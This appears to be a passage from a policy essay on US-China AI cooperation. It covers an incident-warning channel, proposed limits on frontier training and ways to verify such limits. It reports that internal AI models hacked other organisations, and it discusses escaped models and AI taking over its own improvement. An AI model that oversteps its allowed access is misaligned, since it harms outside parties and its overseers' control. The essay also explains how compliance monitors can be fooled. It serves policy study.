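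The communication equipment was available in 2023, but China chose not to use it. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before their leaders have settled on a position, and a refusal can also be a protest. The two governments could reduce this problem by separating acknowledgement from discussion. A duty officer would have to confirm within, say, 30 minutes that a warning had arrived and had gone to the engineers who could act on it. This confirmation would not commit Beijing to a position on who was to blame.

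Beijing has also closed whole channels to show displeasure. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If Beijing sees AI talks as it saw the climate talks, it could suspend them too, probably when tension is high and an incident would be most dangerous. The two governments could therefore agree to keep the warning line open even if either side suspends the dialogue. The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, included in China's September list, would provide a second channel.

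### When a warning is believable

Sun says that a notification system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. This is partly right. The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender in general, but it does have to think the sender is more likely to issue a warning after an accident than during an attack.

Suppose Chinese officials detect an intrusion from American servers and think there is a 30% chance that it is an accident. They expect Washington to send a warning in 90% of real accidents. They also think that a deliberate attacker would send a false warning, as an excuse, with probability *f*. After a warning arrives, the chance of an accident is

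(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*).

If *f* is 0.9, the answer is still 30%, and they have learned nothing from the warning. If *f* is 0.5, the answer rises to 44%, and if *f* is 0.1, to 79%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the channel becomes more useful as false warnings become rarer.

The sender can make a warning more believable by sending it before the other side has noticed anything, since an attacker who did this would give away the attack. It can also include details that the receiver can check and use, such as the network addresses the model is working from. Both are reasons to set a short time limit for sending warnings. Routine use would also help, because officials who had exchanged a dozen accurate reports about minor incidents would have some evidence of how honest the other side was.

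### Insight or empty words

Supporters of the talks say they are useful even without an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, as saying that the talks provide "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Her argument could persuade American hawks, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible, and they can also use the talks to learn about the United States.

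The stronger argument for talks is that they could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which benefits both. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that working-level contacts could make the current stability more durable than the leaders' friendship alone could. The Geneva talks support his point, since they ended after a single election, with few people left to continue them.

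Sceptics fear that Washington will make real concessions in return for vague promises, and the promises have been vague. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that competition makes it very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together.

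There is less evidence of concessions. Neither government's September list mentions chips. The closest is the administration's reported reluctance to add DeepSeek and other companies to the Entity List, though that reluctance had more to do with general tensions. The sceptics' worry would be much more serious if Beijing asked for chips in return for staffing the incident channel or answering its calls. Washington would have good reason to refuse, because the channel protects China as much as it protects the United States.

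### Tighter chip rules in the same week

The November rule on remote access to chips, the latest restriction, took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent's Treasury Department, which was responsible for the American side of the AI dialogue, also helped produce the rule.

The meeting still went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and an upbeat tone, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Bessent argued that competition is unrelated to a promise to keep humans involved in military operations. He seems to be right about agreements of this kind. China doesn't need American chips to keep an officer in charge of a missile, and losing access to those chips doesn't make it safer to let a machine decide whether to launch it.

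Beijing also had other reasons to stay friendly, since it was hosting the summit and its trade truce with Washington runs only until 10 January 2027. Its friendliness in Shenzhen therefore doesn't show that it would accept further restrictions as calmly after the truce expires, or that it would sign an agreement limiting its own developers while the restrictions stayed in place. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

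Talks can most easily continue alongside restrictions when they cover things neither side would want to give up in retaliation. An incident channel qualifies if both governments believe an escaped model could hurt them. They would be wise to agree on its staff and procedures before the truce runs out, because a working channel is harder to use as a bargaining chip than one they have only announced.

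## Proposals for a verified US-China slowdown

An incident channel requires very little sacrifice from the United States and China, but under a mutual limit on frontier development, both would give up progress they expect to bring wealth and military power. Each would therefore want proof that the other was also holding back.

Support for such a limit grew in the summer of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations, and both briefly paused training. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development.

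Neither government took up the idea. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Beijing also rejected Amodei's call. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) thought Beijing might change its mind if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Just before Xi's visit to Washington, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping deal unlikely but saw room for narrower cooperation. After the summit, in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) complained that the leaders had chosen ceremony over action.

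### What slowing down alone achieves

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do reliably what its developers intend). He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law setting speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

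In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors can keep training.

A whole country that stopped alone would gain more time, but still not much. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December 2026 suggests that catching up would now take about half as long. If China stopped too, Scher and colleagues expected developers elsewhere to need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

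### Trading restrictions for restraint

China's agreement is valuable to the United States. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

An invented example shows why the threat and the equal terms depend on each other. Suppose Beijing values an unrestricted race at 5, a deal that lets it catch up at 4, a race under severe American restrictions at 3, and a deal that keeps it second at 2. Without a threat, Beijing races, because 5 is more than 4. If it believes that Washington will otherwise impose the restrictions, it takes the equal deal, because 4 is more than 3, but it still refuses the deal that keeps it second, because 2 is less than 3. Beijing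 probably sees Amodei's plan, in which both countries slow down while the United States keeps its export controls, as a deal that keeps it second.

The threat would be hard to use because Washington already restricts the obvious targets, which are chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing. After Washington's reversals on the H20 chip, Beijing may also doubt that an agreement would bring lasting relief. China can retaliate too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

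The kind of limit determines what happens to the American lead. Halving both countries' speed would keep the United States ahead for longer, whereas under a shared ceiling on the size of a training run, American companies would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while Chinese companies caught up. A ceiling is therefore much closer to what Goldstein and Salib think China would accept. The United States could still run more copies of its models and do more experiments, because it has more chips, but it would have to give up its lead in the models themselves.

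### A draft treaty and a shorter list

Scher and colleagues openly accept that loss. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. Campaigners had already drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons, but MIRI's draft is much more detailed.

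MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid companies to repeat that training run. People could keep using existing models. In practice this is a halt, and MIRI thinks it might have to last for decades.

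The United States and China would lead an executive council that governs the treaty. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. Members would punish violations with sanctions at first, but could go as far as disrupting another country's AI project.

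An authoritarian government could use these powers, which include tracking AI researchers and concentrating chips in a few places, to control its citizens. Scher and colleagues admit this danger, but think that a private company or government with sole control of superintelligence would be more dangerous. They also admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

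The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute in Washington, wrote a list that could serve as such a start. It recommended that the two governments:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- define which dangers from frontier AI would justify slowing down
- hold regular meetings of a working group on pacing
- publish their research on alignment and control
- have both presidents issue a joint statement on the loss of control

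The governments have since announced a warning channel and a dialogue, but no agreed definition of a danger that would make them slow down. The definition matters to Beijing, whose state broadcaster asked in a post before the September talks for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. A real limit would need much checking, but the five items need little because none of them requires either country to give up a training run.

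### What inspectors would have to check

To verify a limit, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, governments need to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn this into four checks:

1. The models and outputs that a developer declares really came from the training and use it describes.
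2. Those models pass the agreed tests.
3. The known data centres did no other work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many places.

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would be of little use if the government could train a model somewhere else, so inspectors would need a complete list of data centres as well as a way to tell what the chips in them are doing.

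A limit on training also doesn't cover the use of existing models. A model that is already dangerous can do harm without more training, and one that can do AI research may help design its successor. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before such models existed, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use them. AI companies already rely on their models for a growing share of their research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to cover some uses too. Baker and colleagues warn that most of their methods work only for activities that need thousands of chips for months.

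### How long a secret training run takes

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips for so long:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, and a typical training run gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 such chips takes

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

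or about 290 days. On 1,000 chips it takes about 79 years. A government that wanted to do this secretly would therefore have to hide something like 100,000 chips for most of a year, along with the roughly 100 megawatts of electricity they use.

Better algorithms steadily weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, reaching the same level will take a ninth of the operations after two years and an eighty-first after four.

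| Progress in algorithms | Operations needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32 days | 322 days | 8.8 years |
| Four years | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 days | 36 days | 357 days |

After four years of algorithmic progress, 1,000 chips could do in a year what once took 100,000 chips 290 days. This is MIRI's main reason for proposing to restrict research as well as chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

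A government could also cheat openly. If it expelled the inspectors and used a million declared chips for the same run, it would finish in 29 days, and other countries would have little time to respond. An agreement that leaves huge data centres in place therefore depends on each side being able to resume its own development quickly, or on both keeping many of their chips switched off.

### Finding the chips

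Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are much easier to confuse with ordinary buildings. The limit in MIRI's treaty is 16 chips, about 1/600 of what satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would have to use sales records, informants and spies to look for small clusters.

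A large hidden project could also be split across many small sites. Twenty buildings with 5,000 chips each would hold the 100,000 chips in the example, and each building would use only about 5 megawatts. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume as a precaution that developers will learn to spread training over several sites with little loss of efficiency.

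Chip inventories can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It had located only 15% of them in specific data centres, though it looked only for large ones. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million belonged to owners in China whom it couldn't name, and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Governments have much more information, but they would still have many chips to find at first.

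Smuggled chips are an obvious source of computing power for a secret project. By Epoch AI's central estimate, about 15% of the computing power smuggled into China would be enough for the 290-day run. The Chinese government may not know where all of these chips are, so even an honest declaration could be incomplete.

New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it leaves, and location checks could later confirm where it is. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's suppliers in China. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous training came to need far fewer chips, the search for hidden sites would fail first, but governments could still track new chips and monitor known sites.

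### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one. One way to tell is to measure the electricity the chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted activity, when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different.

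Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary use. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier studies trained their detectors on examples of forbidden work, and some of those detectors did much worse against tricks that weren't in those examples. One caught only 43% of the training disguised in one particular way.

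The new method also has a serious weakness. Inspectors record permitted work on the operator's own chip, and the operator can secretly train a model during the recording. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of forbidden training. The monitor still caught ordinary training, so a simple check would have suggested that it was working.

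The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool the detector. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. This is reasonable, since a large training run needs many chips.

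Another method is to record the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips so that both sides could check it later. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that Amodo is building on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines such network taps with rerunning some of the declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing similar tools on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the failures.

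Inspectors would have to repeat only a small sample. Suppose an operator has falsified 1% of its records and the inspectors rerun 300 of them, chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95.

They would also have to check that the records covered all the chips' work. If sensors can measure total use to within 5%, an operator with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which would take 16 years to complete the run of 10²⁷ operations. A country with two million chips could hide the work of 100,000. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China by the UN panel's estimate, so the same percentage error would let it hide more. China would therefore have good reason to ask for more accurate sensors than the United States might think necessary.

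### Inspecting without seeing the secrets

All this monitoring could expose what companies and governments most want to protect. A Chinese inspector who could read an American company's training code could take its best ideas home. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and propose to reduce it with a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. It would work as follows:

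1. Equipment in the developer's data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the code and data that the chips use. Nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint.
2. The developer later sends the code and data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. A computer there makes a new fingerprint and compares the two. If the developer has changed anything, they won't match.
4. The computer runs tests that the inspectors have supplied and reports only whether the developer kept to the rules.

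The inspectors never see the code. Their tests also stay hidden from the developer, so inspectors could check for knowledge of biological weapons without passing any on.

Parts of this already work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. It showed how several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on private data without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration relied on secure modes that chips such as the H100 already have. But chipmakers designed those modes for commercial customers, and Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to assume they could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

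### How soon the tools could be ready

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small sites look like ordinary buildings | In use |
| Chip inventories | Where new chips go | Older and smuggled chips may be missing | Feasible while few factories make the chips |
| Security features inside chips | What code a chip ran | Nobody can easily prove that a chip has no back door | Some exist, but new ones would take years |
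| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides have to trust the device | Pilots under way |
| Power and current sensors | Whether a chip is training | A false baseline can blind them | Laboratory prototype |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Secret sites and projects | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing | Available now |

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on the work done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because companies would have to design and make them, then replace the old chips. Baker and colleagues thought that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until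 researchers had made much more progress. The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worked on both.

The pilots of 2026 are a real advance, but Harack still thought in April that a robust system would take a few years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has even built a prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run cryptographically before it can start.

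Five years of work starting now would end in late 2031, while Anthropic expects the decisive AI systems by 2028. An agreement before then would need cruder methods. The simplest is to switch chips off, because inspectors can confirm that a building is using almost no power much more easily than they can confirm what its chips are calculating. MIRI's proposed treaty provides for this wherever other checks are inadequate. Shutting chips down would be extremely expensive for companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which gives them a strong commercial reason to pay for better verification.

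### What happened with germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme existed in 1992.

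The lack of inspections also fed false suspicions. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme. He changed his mind after visiting American sites with a Soviet delegation in 1991. Mutual inspection in the 1970s might have exposed the Soviet programme, and would at least have removed one excuse for it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was much more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, and each sent inspectors to watch. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile, but the scans were limited to what they needed to know. Inspections ended in 2001.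 The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty five years later.

Frontier AI training is currently easier to detect than a germ weapons programme, which can use a laboratory that looks like a vaccine plant. Like a missile programme, it needs large sites and specialised equipment from a few factories. But if the computing operations needed to train a model of a given capability keep falling to a third each year, training will become harder to detect, and an agreement that relies on finding large data centres will stop working.

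Chinese officials may also draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist describes reminding someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had gradually built up nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An adviser who associates arms control with the Soviet collapse will be slow to recommend it, even though arms control didn't cause the collapse.

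### Closed societies and closed laboratories

Some ways of checking compliance are harder in an authoritarian state. Journalists, local planning records and company accounts reveal a good deal about American data centres. An engineer in China who reported a secret project would risk prison and would find few newspapers or courts willing to help. Interviews are also less useful if the security services prepare the witnesses. This matters because Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers and interviews among the methods closest to ready for use.

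Satellites and sensors depend much less on a country's politics. Cottier and Bye could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from photographs of its roofs. The Soviet Union, which had rejected on-site inspections as spying for decades, accepted them under Mikhail Gorbachev without first becoming a democracy. An authoritarian government can let inspectors into particular buildings if its leaders think the agreement is worth it.

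American secrecy has obstructed inspections too. In the negotiations over the 1987 treaty, the United States asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, then withdrew the demand when Moscow seemed ready to accept it. American intelligence agencies and defence companies didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. In 2001 Washington rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets.

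American AI laboratories would raise the same problem. They haven't released their strongest models, and they already accuse Chinese companies of copying the models they sell. The US government hasn't published its own framework for testing models. China's state broadcaster asked why Beijing should disclose risks before Washington had investigated its own companies and made them accept outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks this demand is easier to meet than it sounds, because an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company. But none of these arrangements lets China check the results itself.

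Either country will be even more reluctant to let inspectors into data centres that run secret military work alongside commercial training. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. Both governments could start now, without an agreement or mutual trust, and it would be much cheaper than moving the equipment later.
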